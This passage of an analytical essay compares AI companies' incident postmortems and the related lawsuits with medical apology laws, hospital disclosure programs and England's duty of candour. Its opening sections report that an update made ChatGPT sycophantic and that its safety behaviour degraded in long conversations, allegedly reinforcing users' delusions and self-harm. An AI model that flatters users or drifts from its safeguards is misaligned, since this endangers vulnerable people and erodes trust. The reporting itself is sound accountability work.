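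The promised actions had no named owners and no deadlines. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) came closer to setting a deadline by previewing 120 days of work on mental health and protections for teenagers. By then the company was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

### Did the promised changes happen?

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. In March, to cut long delays, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers. Later that month a bug made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so it seemed forgetful. In April a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. The original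 tests had missed the problem over several weeks, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop from that one instruction.

Anthropic admitted that at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product had reproduced the complaints. This seems to count against its promise of more sensitive tests, although the 2025 promises were mainly about the servers that run the model, and the 2026 faults lay in the software around it. Anthropic also wrote that it could immediately confirm that those servers were working properly, which it couldn't do in August 2025, so some of the earlier work may have helped. This time it promised gradual releases and a trial period for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which gave users some compensation without Anthropic having to work out whom the faults had affected.

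Most of the evidence on OpenAI comes from its own measurements. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model that August, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave at least a quarter fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. After a further update in October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that responses falling short of the company's standards had dropped by 65 to 80%. The Decoder reported that compliance with those standards on emotional dependency, the category closest to sycophancy, rose from 50% to 97%. It also reported that outside experts had reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

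These are large improvements, if the tests are good ones. But the tests measure how the models answer, while OpenAI's main promise was about how it decides what to release. They don't show whether a tester's hunch would now stop an update that users liked. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the sycophancy review, says that OpenAI doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. But OpenAI still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and a flattering chatbot could do well on that measure too.

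Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements on sycophancy with what the company had done. An outside group can test the model OpenAI releases, but it can't see which updates the company held back or whose advice it overruled. A hospital's quality committee could find out the equivalent about its own hospital.

### Who decides what counts as a cause?

The two companies protected their staff much as a blameless hospital review protects a nurse. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch, and Anthropic named people only to credit them for writing or helping with the postmortem. This protection seems right for the testers and engineers.

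The companies, however, were reviewing themselves, and reviewers have to stop asking "why" somewhere. OpenAI stopped at its decision to trust the A/B test over the testers. It could also have asked why it released an update with known doubts to all its users in about a day. If it had, it might have promised slower releases, as Anthropic did in 2026. At an M&M conference, a colleague who was on the ward that night can object that the presenter left something out. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic may have been able to object internally, but readers of the published reviews can't know what objections anyone raised.

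Anthropic also chose the wording that decides whether an incident counts as a broken promise. In 2025 it said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, as many users suspected. In 2026 it repeated that "we never intentionally degrade our models" in the same post that described lowering Claude's default reasoning. Its own tests had shown that this would make Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster. Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff," which is fair because it had told users about the change and they could reverse it in the settings. But a programmer who kept the default and got worse code could just as fairly call it intentional degradation.

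### How an admission became evidence

Outsiders can use lawsuits to dispute a company's account of the causes, and they can also use what the company has openly admitted against it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The flattering update came out two weeks later, so OpenAI's sycophancy review does not cover the version he used. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. In its post on helping people in crisis, published the same day, the company disclosed that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules.

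That warning could help parents, but the Raine family's lawyers also used it against OpenAI. In October 2025, their firm, Edelson PC, devoted a section of its *First Amended Complaint* to what it called an admission. To win on failure to warn, the Raines need to show that OpenAI knew or could have known of the danger. Their lawyers argued that the company had now conceded this, that the failure occurred in ordinary use, and that OpenAI had kept GPT-4o on the market anyway. They repeated the point in the negligence claim with the words "by its own admission." They also cited test results that OpenAI had published with GPT-5. According to the lawyers, GPT-4o had scored 100% on a category of self-harm tests that used single questions, but 73.5% when the tests used longer conversations.

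The statement is weaker evidence than this suggests. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", without saying when, so the statement doesn't show whether it knew before April 11, which is what matters for the Raines. The lawyers allowed for this by arguing that OpenAI had discovered the weakness either in testing before GPT-4o's release or in the months afterwards.

Elsewhere in the same complaint, they called the explanation a distraction and said the real cause was a deliberate change of rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI's published guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. New guidelines that month required it to stay in the conversation and point the user to help. TIME (2025) reported that, according to the family's lawyers, this changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The lawyers are treating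 OpenAI's statement as true evidence of what the company knew, but as a misleading explanation of why Adam died. These positions are consistent, because a company can admit a real fault that isn't the main one.

It is hard to say how much candor hurt OpenAI's legal position. The Raines sued on the day the statement appeared, so it didn't prompt their suit, and they could have sought the company's test results in legal discovery. The statement did give them something to quote before discovery, and *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended complaint, said OpenAI "was forced to admit" the problem. But silence was legally risky too, because the Raines are also suing over the lack of a warning, and their complaint about concealment would have been stronger if OpenAI had said nothing. Admitting the problem a year earlier would have helped the family more, and the admission would probably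 have been less useful to their lawyers.

Seven other suits, filed in November 2025, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). In one, Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks blames ChatGPT for a mental health crisis and calls his ordeal "the predictable result" of design choices. OpenAI's May review supports the allegation about internal warnings only indirectly, because it described unease about an April 2025 update, not about GPT-4o's original release a year earlier. But it does confirm that OpenAI released at least one update despite doubts from its own testers.

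OpenAI disputes the Raines' account. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats and that OpenAI's response to the complaint included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. To protect Adam, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, but his parents chose to keep only a selection of them sealed.

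### Where the lawsuits stand

In early February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from around California and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' suit is one of the 12, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The ruling was narrow, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge rejected the argument that a related state case should end the federal one, but did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

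*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week. By December 1 the coordinated California proceeding had reached 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published the same day, describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

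## Apology laws and hospital programs that disclose and compensate

When OpenAI explained that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, the Raine family's lawyers used the explanation against the company. American doctors have long feared that an apology to a patient would be used against them too. Most states have responded with apology laws, which prevent some or all of an apology from being used in court as evidence of fault. Some hospitals have also set up communication-and-resolution programs, which investigate harm, explain it to the patient and offer compensation where care was substandard. Supporters of both expected fewer lawsuits, but the apology laws may have led to more. The hospital programs seem at least not to have increased the number.

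### What the laws protect

Witnesses usually can't prove a claim in court by repeating what someone said elsewhere. American courts make an exception for statements by the opposing party, so a patient who sues can normally use the doctor's apology as evidence. Other rules protect what people say in settlement talks or mediation, but may not cover a bedside apology the day after an injury. Lawyers and insurers may therefore discourage apologies altogether (Robbennolt, 2003, *Apologies and Legal Settlement*). *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) cites a survey of hospital risk managers in which 92% responded to mistakes with an explanation and 68% with an apology, but only 33% accepted responsibility.

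Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986 and Texas the second in 1999. By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had one. McMichael (2019) explains in *The Failure of “Sorry”* that most of the laws cover only healthcare, and most protect only expressions of sympathy.

Suppose that the 100 mg dose in the earlier example had reached the patient. Under a sympathy-only law, the doctor could safely say:

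"I'm sorry that you've been through this."

If the doctor went on to explain the error, the patient's lawyer could repeat the explanation to a jury. These laws therefore protect the expression of sympathy, which is the part of an apology least useful to a plaintiff. When California's legislators passed their law, they gave the example of a driver who apologizes after a collision and adds that he was on his cell phone. The jury can hear about the phone but not the sympathy.

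A broader law also protects an admission of fault:

"I'm sorry, I approved ten times the dose you needed."

In 2003, Colorado became the first state to protect admissions of fault, but only those made by healthcare providers. McMichael counts five states with such laws, including Georgia, whose law covers admissions of "mistake" or "error". The count depends on how one reads the statutes, and Ho and Liu mention another count of eight.

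British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 is broader still, because it protects admissions of fault in civil disputes generally and so covers companies and public bodies as well as doctors. A law like this could apply to a corporate apology after an AI incident, such as OpenAI's to Australia in 2026. California's law would not have kept OpenAI's statement about its safeguards out of evidence, because it protects only expressions of sympathy to an injured person or their family.

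None of these laws stops a patient from proving the error with other evidence. A patient who hears "I approved ten times the dose" can't quote the doctor in court, but can ask for the chart and hire an expert to prove the overdose.

Some critics object to the protection on moral grounds. The lawyer Lee Taft argued that people who apologize expose themselves to the consequences of what they did, and that an apology loses its moral meaning when the law removes those consequences. If patients feel the same way, protected apologies might do little to calm them.

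### Experiments on apologies and settlement

Robbennolt tested this by asking university staff to imagine that a neighbor on a bicycle had hit them and broken their arm. The neighbor offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. In one version, the neighbor did not apologize. In another, the neighbor offered a partial apology that expressed only sympathy. In a third, the neighbor offered a full apology, expressing sympathy and also admitting that the accident was all the neighbor's fault, for riding too fast and not looking.

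| Response to the same offer | No apology | Partial apology | Full apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept it | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Would reject it | 43% | 25% | about 14% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | about 14% |
| How much regret the neighbor felt (out of 5) | 2.86 | 2.63 | 4.14 |
| How badly the neighbor had behaved (out of 5) | 4.05 | 3.85 | 3.10 |
| How well the offer made up for the injury (out of 5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

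Participants judged the neighbor's riding less harshly after a full apology, even though the neighbor had admitted to riding carelessly. The partial apology mainly left them unsure what to do. People often cite these acceptance rates, but they come from only about 20 participants per version. The full-apology and no-apology groups differed in how many accepted rather than rejected the offer, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

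The whole experiment had 145 participants, because Robbennolt also varied the law. In some versions, another neighbor, a lawyer, explained either that the apology could be used in court or that it could not. The rule made no detectable difference to whether participants would settle or how sincere they found the apology. They noticed the rule and were more likely to suspect that a protected apology was meant to prevent a lawsuit, but they didn't hold this against the neighbor who apologized. This suggests that Taft's objection matters less to injured people than one might expect.

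A second experiment, with 361 people, varied the severity of the injury and how clearly the cyclist was at fault. This time apologies had no significant effect on settlement, although full apologies still improved people's opinion of the cyclist. After a severe injury, participants assigned more responsibility to a cyclist who offered only sympathy (a partial apology) than to one who offered no apology. They found a partial apology more adequate than none when the injury was minor or the fault unclear. So an apology that only expresses sympathy, the kind most state laws protect, may be a poor response to a serious medical error.

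Robbennolt later surveyed more than 550 people about settlement negotiations in a hypothetical injury case and found that apologies generally reduced how much money they demanded, the University of Illinois News Bureau reported. But doctors have some reason to fear apologizing, because juries may react differently from people negotiating a settlement. In a mock-jury experiment that Robbennolt describes, participants awarded more compensation when the doctor had expressed remorse both at the time of the injury and at trial.

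An experiment about an obvious accident, such as a bicycle hitting a pedestrian, also can't show how people react when they learn of a mistake from the apology. A patient who gets worse after treatment may not know that anyone made a mistake until the doctor apologizes.

### What happened in states that passed the laws

Ho and Liu compared how payments in real malpractice cases changed in states that adopted apology laws with how they changed over the same years in states that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for trends that affect every state, such as a national fall in malpractice payments. It assumes that payments in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the laws. The data, from a federal database, covered about 225,000 payments for incidents since 1991.

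In cases of major permanent injury or death, claims settled 19 to 20% faster in states with apology laws, and payments were roughly $55,000 to $73,000 lower. The number of paid claims for insignificant injuries fell by 16 to 18%. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effect of Apologies on Medical Malpractice Payments*, Ho and Liu put the average saving at $32,000. The savings were particularly large in obstetrics and anesthesia and in cases involving infants.

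Ho and Liu also found that the number of paid claims across all injuries was 14 to 15% higher under the laws, which seemed to conflict with their other results. They attribute the increase to faster settlement. Data that end in 2009 include a 2006 case that settles in three years, but not one that takes five. To check this explanation, they looked at four states that had passed laws before 2002, where cases had had more time to close. The increase came mostly from recent incidents and disappeared for older ones, as expected if cases were settling faster, but four states are a small sample.

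McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) obtained records from a large national malpractice insurer that covered about 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty over eight years. The records included claims that ended without payment, which are missing from the federal database. Among the physicians who regularly performed surgery, apology laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or the average payment.

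For the others, the laws seemed to backfire. The number of claims didn't change, but each was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, and payouts more than doubled, according to Vanderbilt University's press release on Newswise. BLG (2019), a Canadian law firm, notes in its summary of the research that fewer patients sent a demand letter without going on to sue. So the laws may have led some patients to sue when they would otherwise have only sent a letter.

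The researchers' explanation is that patients often recognize surgical errors themselves. Someone who learns that a sponge is still in their abdomen doesn't need an apology to know something went wrong. But a patient whose illness gets worse can't easily tell whether the doctor overlooked a symptom or it was just bad luck. An apology might reveal the oversight, and the law wouldn't stop the patient from suing over it.

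### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used different data. Ho and Liu had data only on claims that ended in payment, so they would have missed an increase in lawsuits that patients lost or dropped. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi had the full range of claims, but from one insurer and one specialty. According to Vanderbilt's release, the data covered about 9,000 providers, about 4% of whom faced a claim. That is only about 360 people, including the surgeons, so a few very large payouts could have greatly affected the averages.

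The difference in data can't fully explain the opposite results, because both studies measured payments. Ho and Liu covered every specialty, so savings in some could have outweighed any increase among non-surgeons in another. Obstetric injuries, where they found some of the largest savings, are often obvious to the family, so an apology would reveal less. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results.

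Neither study observed actual apologies, so both relied on the assumption that the laws led doctors to apologize more, and neither could assess how good the apologies were. If doctors without training responded to the new laws with vague expressions of regret, they may have alerted patients to an error without satisfying them. This would fit Robbennolt's findings on partial apologies. According to Vanderbilt's release, lawsuits and payouts are lower in some health systems that train staff in when and how to apologize.

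Later work supports the more pessimistic view. In *Insuring Apologies* (2020), McMichael found that the laws raised doctors' malpractice premiums by 10 to 16%, or about $5,000 a year for surgeons and $7,200 for obstetricians. Ho and Liu had found almost no significant effect on premiums. The increase for surgeons is puzzling because McMichael's earlier study had found that their risk of claims barely changed.

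McMichael also tested whether apology laws made doctors less likely to practice defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued. *The Failure of “Sorry”* used records of 1.6 million hospital stays by heart attack patients between 1999 and 2011. The laws did not reduce intensive treatment, and patients stayed in the hospital longer. The study also found some evidence of a higher risk of death, although it is hard to see how an apology law could have caused that.

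I wouldn't expect passing one of these laws today to reduce lawsuits in a state. The insurer's records are better evidence on this than the federal data because they include the lawsuits that doctors won. But a rise in lawsuits isn't necessarily bad for patients. If a patient learns of an error through an apology and then wins compensation, the law has increased the doctor's liability but also helped an injured person.

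### How a communication-and-resolution program works

The University of Michigan Health System began its program in 2001, ten years before Michigan had an apology law, so during those years patients could use its doctors' disclosures in court. *Early action on medical errors cuts claims costs* (Harvard Gazette, 2010) describes how the program looked for errors without waiting for patients to complain, told patients about them, and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault.

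If the 100 mg had reached the patient, the nurse or doctor would begin the process by reporting the error. Staff would treat the effects of the overdose and promptly tell the patient what they knew, even if that was only that the dose was too high. They would also say that the hospital was investigating and would share its findings. This first conversation is risky because early explanations are often wrong, and the patient may later remember a guess as something the hospital had promised.

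Reviewers would then work out what happened and whether the care was reasonable. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, recommend that a patient safety leader oversee the investigation. They argue that an investigation that doesn't have to wait for litigation is more likely to expose dangers, including problems with how particular professionals behave. A lawsuit can take years, and in the meantime the same screen might mislead another doctor.

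Next, Michigan would explain its findings to the patient. If the care was substandard, the hospital would apologize and make an offer without waiting for a lawsuit. If the reviewers thought the care was reasonable, the hospital would explain why and defend it in court if necessary. A hospital that paid for every bad outcome would imply that its staff had made mistakes even when they hadn't.

A patient who accepts an offer normally gives up the right to sue, and one who rejects it can still go to court. Either way, the findings should go to the people who can fix the problem. CANDOR, the federal government's version, also includes support for the staff involved. For the patient, the main difference from an M&M conference is that someone is responsible for telling them what the hospital learned.

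### What changed at Michigan

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared Michigan's claims before and after the program, using records from 1995 to 2007. The monthly rate of new claims fell by 36%, and the rate of lawsuits by 65%. Claims were also resolved about 26% faster. Compensation costs fell by nearly 60%, and the average cost of a lawsuit dropped from just over $400,000 to just over $225,000, according to McMichael's summary.

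Richard Boothman, who built and led the program, and his colleagues had earlier reported that payments per case fell by 47% and that the time to resolve a case dropped from 20 months to six. Boothman also co-wrote the 2010 study, so neither report was independent of the program, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

These large changes rule out the worst fear, that telling patients about errors would flood Michigan with claims, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the program. Like most studies of redesigned M&M conferences, this one had no control hospital, and several other things could have lowered claims. The Hospitalist pointed out that the state had reformed its malpractice law in 1994, and the effects may have taken years to appear. Ho and Liu note that total malpractice payments were falling nationally after 2001. Michigan's hospitals may also have become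 safer, which would have reduced claims whatever they told patients.

According to The Hospitalist's summary, a comparison with 20 physician insurers suggested that Michigan's costs and resolution times had improved more than those of its peers. This helps answer the objection about statewide trends, but not the one about other changes within the hospital. Kachalia told the Harvard Gazette that the decrease might have had several causes.

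Hospitals that volunteer for such a program also tend to be unusual. Ho and Liu suggest that the leaders who introduce these programs are often charismatic reformers who change other things at the same time. A biostatistician quoted by American Medical News (2010) wanted evidence from more sites before concluding that the approach would work elsewhere. The best-known other example at the time was a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, which in 1999 had reported savings from its own disclosure program.

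### Programs in other hospitals

A 2017 study by Mello and colleagues provided a better test by examining a program at two Massachusetts hospital systems. The hospitals mostly followed the procedure. Few of the events they reviewed qualified for compensation, and only a small share led to claims or lawsuits.

Kachalia and colleagues followed this in 2018 with a study of four Massachusetts hospitals, which compared trends before and after the program with trends at similar hospitals that had not adopted it. The rate of new claims and the cost of legal defense improved at some of the four, other measures didn't change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. This is stronger evidence than the Michigan study because it has a comparison group, and it shows a smaller benefit. A hospital considering a program should probably expect its liability costs to stay about the same, though they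 may fall.

An attempt in Washington State failed for more practical reasons. Several hospitals and clinics tried to run a joint program with a liability insurer that covered many of the doctors. They resolved some individual cases but never got the program working. The organizations didn't fully trust one another, the insurer was too far removed from patient care, and some doctors wouldn't take part. At Michigan, one organization could investigate an error, decide who was responsible and pay for it, while in Washington an offer to a patient could require agreement on fault among several parties who each had a reason to blame another.

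The overdose example would raise the same difficulty. The hospital might say that the AI assistant proposed a dangerous dose, and the developer might say that the doctor should have caught it. The patient could wait a long time for an explanation that both accepted.

Larger health systems have since tried the approach. MedStar Health introduced CANDOR at ten hospitals from April 2014. But in a summary for a December 2017 conference, MedStar's David Mayer wrote that such programs "remain the exception in healthcare", despite support from patients and good results from early adopters (*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*).

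A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found five studies of these programs and apology laws. Three reported fewer claims, lower costs and quicker handling, and a fourth had mixed results. The programs and the laws seem to have different effects, but the review grouped them together, so its total is hard to interpret. None of the studies in the whole review measured whether patients were less likely to die or suffer harm. This is a serious gap because supporters argue that the programs make care safer as well as reducing legal costs.

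Hospitals that have adopted a program may not follow it every time. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, a 2025 paper by a working group from hospitals with these programs, says that implementation is inconsistent and calls for standard performance measures, including patients' experiences and whether the programs treat different groups equally. One obstacle is that clinicians and hospitals worry about the reputational and legal risks of being measured. Without such measures, an outsider would have trouble noticing if a hospital applied its program only to the errors it expected the patient to discover anyway.

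Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that reliable disclosure is still hard to achieve after 25 years of effort. They attribute some of the difficulty to human nature, because people minimize what happened and hope the problem will go away. Most harm also involves a team and a faulty system, so it may not be obvious who should speak to the patient.

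### The forecast that disclosure would increase claims

In 2007 Studdert and colleagues predicted that routine disclosure would probably lead to more malpractice claims and higher costs. Their model used experts' estimates of how injured patients would react. They started from the fact that most people injured by poor care never sue, often because they don't know what happened.

Suppose that 100 patients suffer serious harm from substandard care, and ten of them would sue if nobody told them about it. The hospital tells all 100. Four of the ten decide not to sue because the hospital was honest, but nine of the other 90 sue after learning of the error. The total rises from ten claims to 15, even though disclosure dissuaded 40% of the patients who would otherwise have sued.

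One likely reason this didn't happen at Michigan is that the program offered money as well as information. A patient who learns of an error and receives a reasonable offer has less need to sue than one who receives only an apology. Michigan also investigated cases before deciding what to offer, so it could explain to some patients that their injuries weren't the result of an error. Staff also may not have disclosed everything. The forecast assumed that hospitals would tell all seriously injured patients, and no hospital has shown that it does.

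Studdert's forecast fits the apology laws better than the hospital programs. The laws encourage doctors to speak but don't require anyone to investigate or pay, and the rise in lawsuits against non-surgeons is roughly what Studdert's reasoning would predict. England has gone further than either approach by making it a legal duty to tell patients about certain harms.

### What patients want and what they receive

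Patients consistently say they want to be told about errors. In a 1996 survey that Robbennolt cites, 98% wanted or expected a doctor to acknowledge an error. Respondents also said they would be more likely to sue or report a doctor who didn't. Among families who had sued over injuries around the time of birth, 24% did so after realizing that doctors had misled them or not been completely honest.

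In a 1994 British study of patients and relatives taking legal action, 37% said they wouldn't have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology. Supporters of apology laws often rely on this finding. But most respondents did not say this, and people already in a dispute may not remember accurately what would have satisfied them. Van Horn, who co-wrote the insurer study, said in Vanderbilt's release that "people sue for money."

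In a study published in 2017, Moore, Bismark and Mello interviewed 30 patients and relatives who had been through programs at three American hospitals. Most had a positive experience overall. They wanted the doctor to listen without interrupting, and they valued conversations that didn't feel adversarial. They also wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent a recurrence, and most said that nobody had told them. A hospital could fix this with little extra work, since it has already done the investigation and would only need to share the result.

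Compensation is more contentious, because a patient without a lawyer may not know what years of further treatment will cost or what a court would award for the injury. The hospital knows both, and its own reviewers decide whether the care was substandard. It can make an offer while the patient is still ill, grateful for the honesty and short of money. A quick settlement saves the patient years of litigation and a lawyer's fee, but it leaves the patient less time to discover a lasting disability before settling.

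Robbennolt's first experiment suggests that this worry is reasonable. More people were willing to accept an offer that covered only out-of-pocket costs after a full apology. The result can fairly be cited both by supporters, as evidence that apologies help resolve disputes, and by critics, as evidence that apologies let the person at fault pay less.

Michigan's savings are open to the same two interpretations. The fall in legal costs is good for almost everyone. The fall in compensation might mean that the hospital injured fewer people or settled before costs mounted, or that injured patients received less than they were owed. The published totals can't show which of these happened. To find out, someone independent of the hospital would have to take a sample of settled cases and compare each payment with the patient's actual losses.

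Hospitals can reduce the risk by encouraging patients to bring a lawyer and by giving them time to consider an offer. Involving lawyers need not make the process hostile. Most of the people Moore and colleagues interviewed, including hospital staff, thought it helped to have the patient's lawyer in the discussions.

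## England's legal duty to tell patients about harm

Since 2014, the duty of candour has legally required English hospitals to tell patients about certain harms and apologize. In America, communication-and-resolution programs are usually voluntary, so a hospital that has one can apply it to some errors and skip others. The English duty gives patients a right to the facts that doesn't depend on a hospital's goodwill, but the regulator has rarely punished anyone for ignoring the duty, and many patients say that hospitals do ignore it.

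### The Mid Staffordshire scandal

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital suffered serious neglect, and some went without water or help with washing. The Mid Staffordshire trust, the public body that ran the hospital, was concentrating on its finances and government targets. Relatives campaigned for a public inquiry, and its chairman, the barrister Robert Francis, reported in February 2013.

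One case before the inquiry involved a 20-year-old man who went to the emergency department after a cycling accident. Staff sent him home with a diagnosis of bruised ribs, and he died of a ruptured spleen. A senior doctor at the hospital wrote a candid report criticizing his care. The trust did not give it to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, so the report did not help the people who most needed to know about the error.

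Francis recommended that the law require healthcare providers to tell patients, or their families, when they believed or suspected that care had caused death or serious injury. Parliament imposed a duty of this kind on National Health Service (NHS) bodies in November 2014. The government extended it to other providers, such as private hospitals and care homes, in April 2015, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Duty of candour review* (2024). The duty falls on the organization, but doctors and nurses also have a separate professional duty to be open with patients, which their own regulators enforce.

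### What the hospital must do

Suppose the 100 mg dose in the earlier example reached a patient in an English hospital, who then spent two nights in intensive care. Regulation 20 sets out the duty to tell patients about harm. Its full text appears in *Regulations for service providers and managers*, from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England.

The hospital must send someone to tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable after it learns of the overdose. That person must give a true account, to the best of the hospital's knowledge, of everything it knows so far, say what further inquiries it thinks appropriate, and apologize. The hospital must also offer reasonable support and keep a written record of the conversation. It must then write to the patient with the same account, details of the inquiries and their results, and another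 apology, and keep copies of the correspondence. If the patient has died or lacks the capacity to deal with the matter, someone acting lawfully on their behalf receives all this instead.

If the hospital knew that its AI assistant had proposed the dose, it would have to tell the patient. The developer has no such duty to the patient, because Regulation 20 applies only to registered care providers. If the developer had seen the same fault at another hospital and kept quiet, this hospital could honestly tell the patient everything it knew and still leave out the most important fact.

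CQC's *Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour* says that the required apology is not an acceptance of liability and doesn't affect the provider's indemnity cover, its insurance against claims. Staff often worry that apologizing will make the hospital liable. The regulation defines an apology as an expression of "sorrow or regret", so the hospital doesn't have to admit fault. "I'm sorry that you've been through this" would be enough. In Robbennolt's second experiment, participants reacted badly to expressions of sympathy like this one when the injury was severe. English patients should at least hear the facts in the same conversation, which most American apology laws do nothing to ensure.

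### Which harms count

The duty applies only to a "notifiable safety incident". The incident must have been unintended or unexpected, it must have happened during care that CQC regulates, and it must reach a threshold of harm in the reasonable opinion of a healthcare professional.

The thresholds differ between NHS bodies and other providers. Two nights in intensive care would probably count as moderate harm in an NHS hospital if the harm was significant, because the definition covers extra time in hospital and transfer to intensive care. In a private hospital, the same overdose would qualify only if it had lasting effects or the patient needed the treatment to prevent death or lasting injury. Conversely, five weeks of pain without extra treatment would qualify in a private hospital, where 28 days of pain is enough, but might not in an NHS one. CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022), its guidance for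 providers, explains that the thresholds were matched to existing reporting systems to save providers work.

A near miss generally falls outside the duty, so the hospital would not have to tell a patient about a wrong dose that a nurse caught before giving it. The words "unintended or unexpected" are harder to apply. According to CQC's guidance, an incident may not qualify if the treatment went as intended and expected, even if it harmed the patient, but a known complication is not always excluded. If a surgeon punctures an organ in one operation out of a thousand, the surgeon could honestly call that an accepted risk and the injured patient could honestly call it unexpected.

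The professional who makes this judgment often works for the hospital that would have to apologize. Patients can't easily challenge a decision not to disclose, because it keeps them from learning that there is anything to challenge.

### The first prosecution

Elsie Woodfield, 91, had an endoscopy at Derriford Hospital in Plymouth in December 2017. The procedure perforated her esophagus, and staff abandoned it. They moved her to a ward for observation, where she collapsed and later died. CQC's *Care Quality Commission prosecutes University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust* (2020) says the trust neither explained openly to her family what had happened nor apologized within a reasonable time.

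According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the trust's incident report did not classify the death as a serious incident, so the family did not get the proper notice, and a later statement to them left out some of the facts. The patient's daughter, Anna Davidson, eventually received a letter of apology but felt it lacked remorse. She still had unanswered questions and found it "impossible to grieve", according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS trust fined for lack of candour in first prosecution*.

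In September 2020 the trust admitted the offense, and magistrates fined it £1,600. With court costs and a surcharge, it paid £12,565 in total.

### How often the regulator acts

CQC has strong formal powers. It can issue warnings and fines, impose conditions on a provider, cancel its registration, or prosecute without warning it first. But according to CQC's *Offences*, it can prosecute a provider only for failing to notify the patient promptly or failing to meet the requirements for that first notice, such as the true account and the apology. A provider has a defense if it took all reasonable steps and acted with due diligence.

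Failing to send the written follow-up is not an offense, although CQC can respond in other ways. It is odd that the criminal law covers the conversation in the first few days, when the hospital may know very little, but not the letter that should tell the patient what the investigation found, such as why they received ten times the right dose.

*Health Services* (Gwynne, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists every successful prosecution up to December 2024.

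| Year | Provider | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Plymouth Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust | £1,600 for one count |
| 2021 | Spire Healthcare | £5,000 for four counts |
| 2022 | Premier Care (Southern) | £3,300 for two offenses |
| 2023 | DM Care | £120,000 for unsafe care, and nothing extra for the candour offense |
| 2024 | Claremont Care Services | £24,000 for unsafe care, and £800 for one candour offense |

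The fines specifically for lack of candour totalled £10,700 over ten years. A sixth case seems to have come later. About Manchester's *Manchester care provider fined after failure of duty of care to patient* reports that Yorklea, a nursing home operator, was fined £1,125 for not telling a resident's family about her worsening pressure sore. By July 2021 the sore had reached the bone, and she died later that month. Her family did not receive an apology until February 2024.

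CQC can also issue fixed penalties of £1,250 without going to court. No public count of them seems reliable. DHSC told Parliament in 2024 that there had been three in 2021, one in 2022 and none in any other year. But CQC's *Trust fined for failures in complying with Duty of Candour regulation* (2019) announced 13 against one trust, Royal Cornwall Hospitals, in October 2019. *Duty of candour*, a review by the law firm HCR Law, counts 17 between 2019 and 2022, worth £21,250 in total. HCR Law's count is more believable because DHSC's figures leave out penalties that CQC itself had announced.

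The Cornwall penalties came from a routine review in which CQC read the trust's own investigations of serious incidents and found breaches in seven of them over about a year. That one review produced most of the fixed penalties in HCR Law's count. The total is probably low more because people rarely read the files than because hospitals rarely break the rule. After the Plymouth case, barristers at Landmark Chambers wrote in *CQC prosecution for breach of the duty of candour* that three cases in nearly six years was very low.

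### Do hospitals comply?

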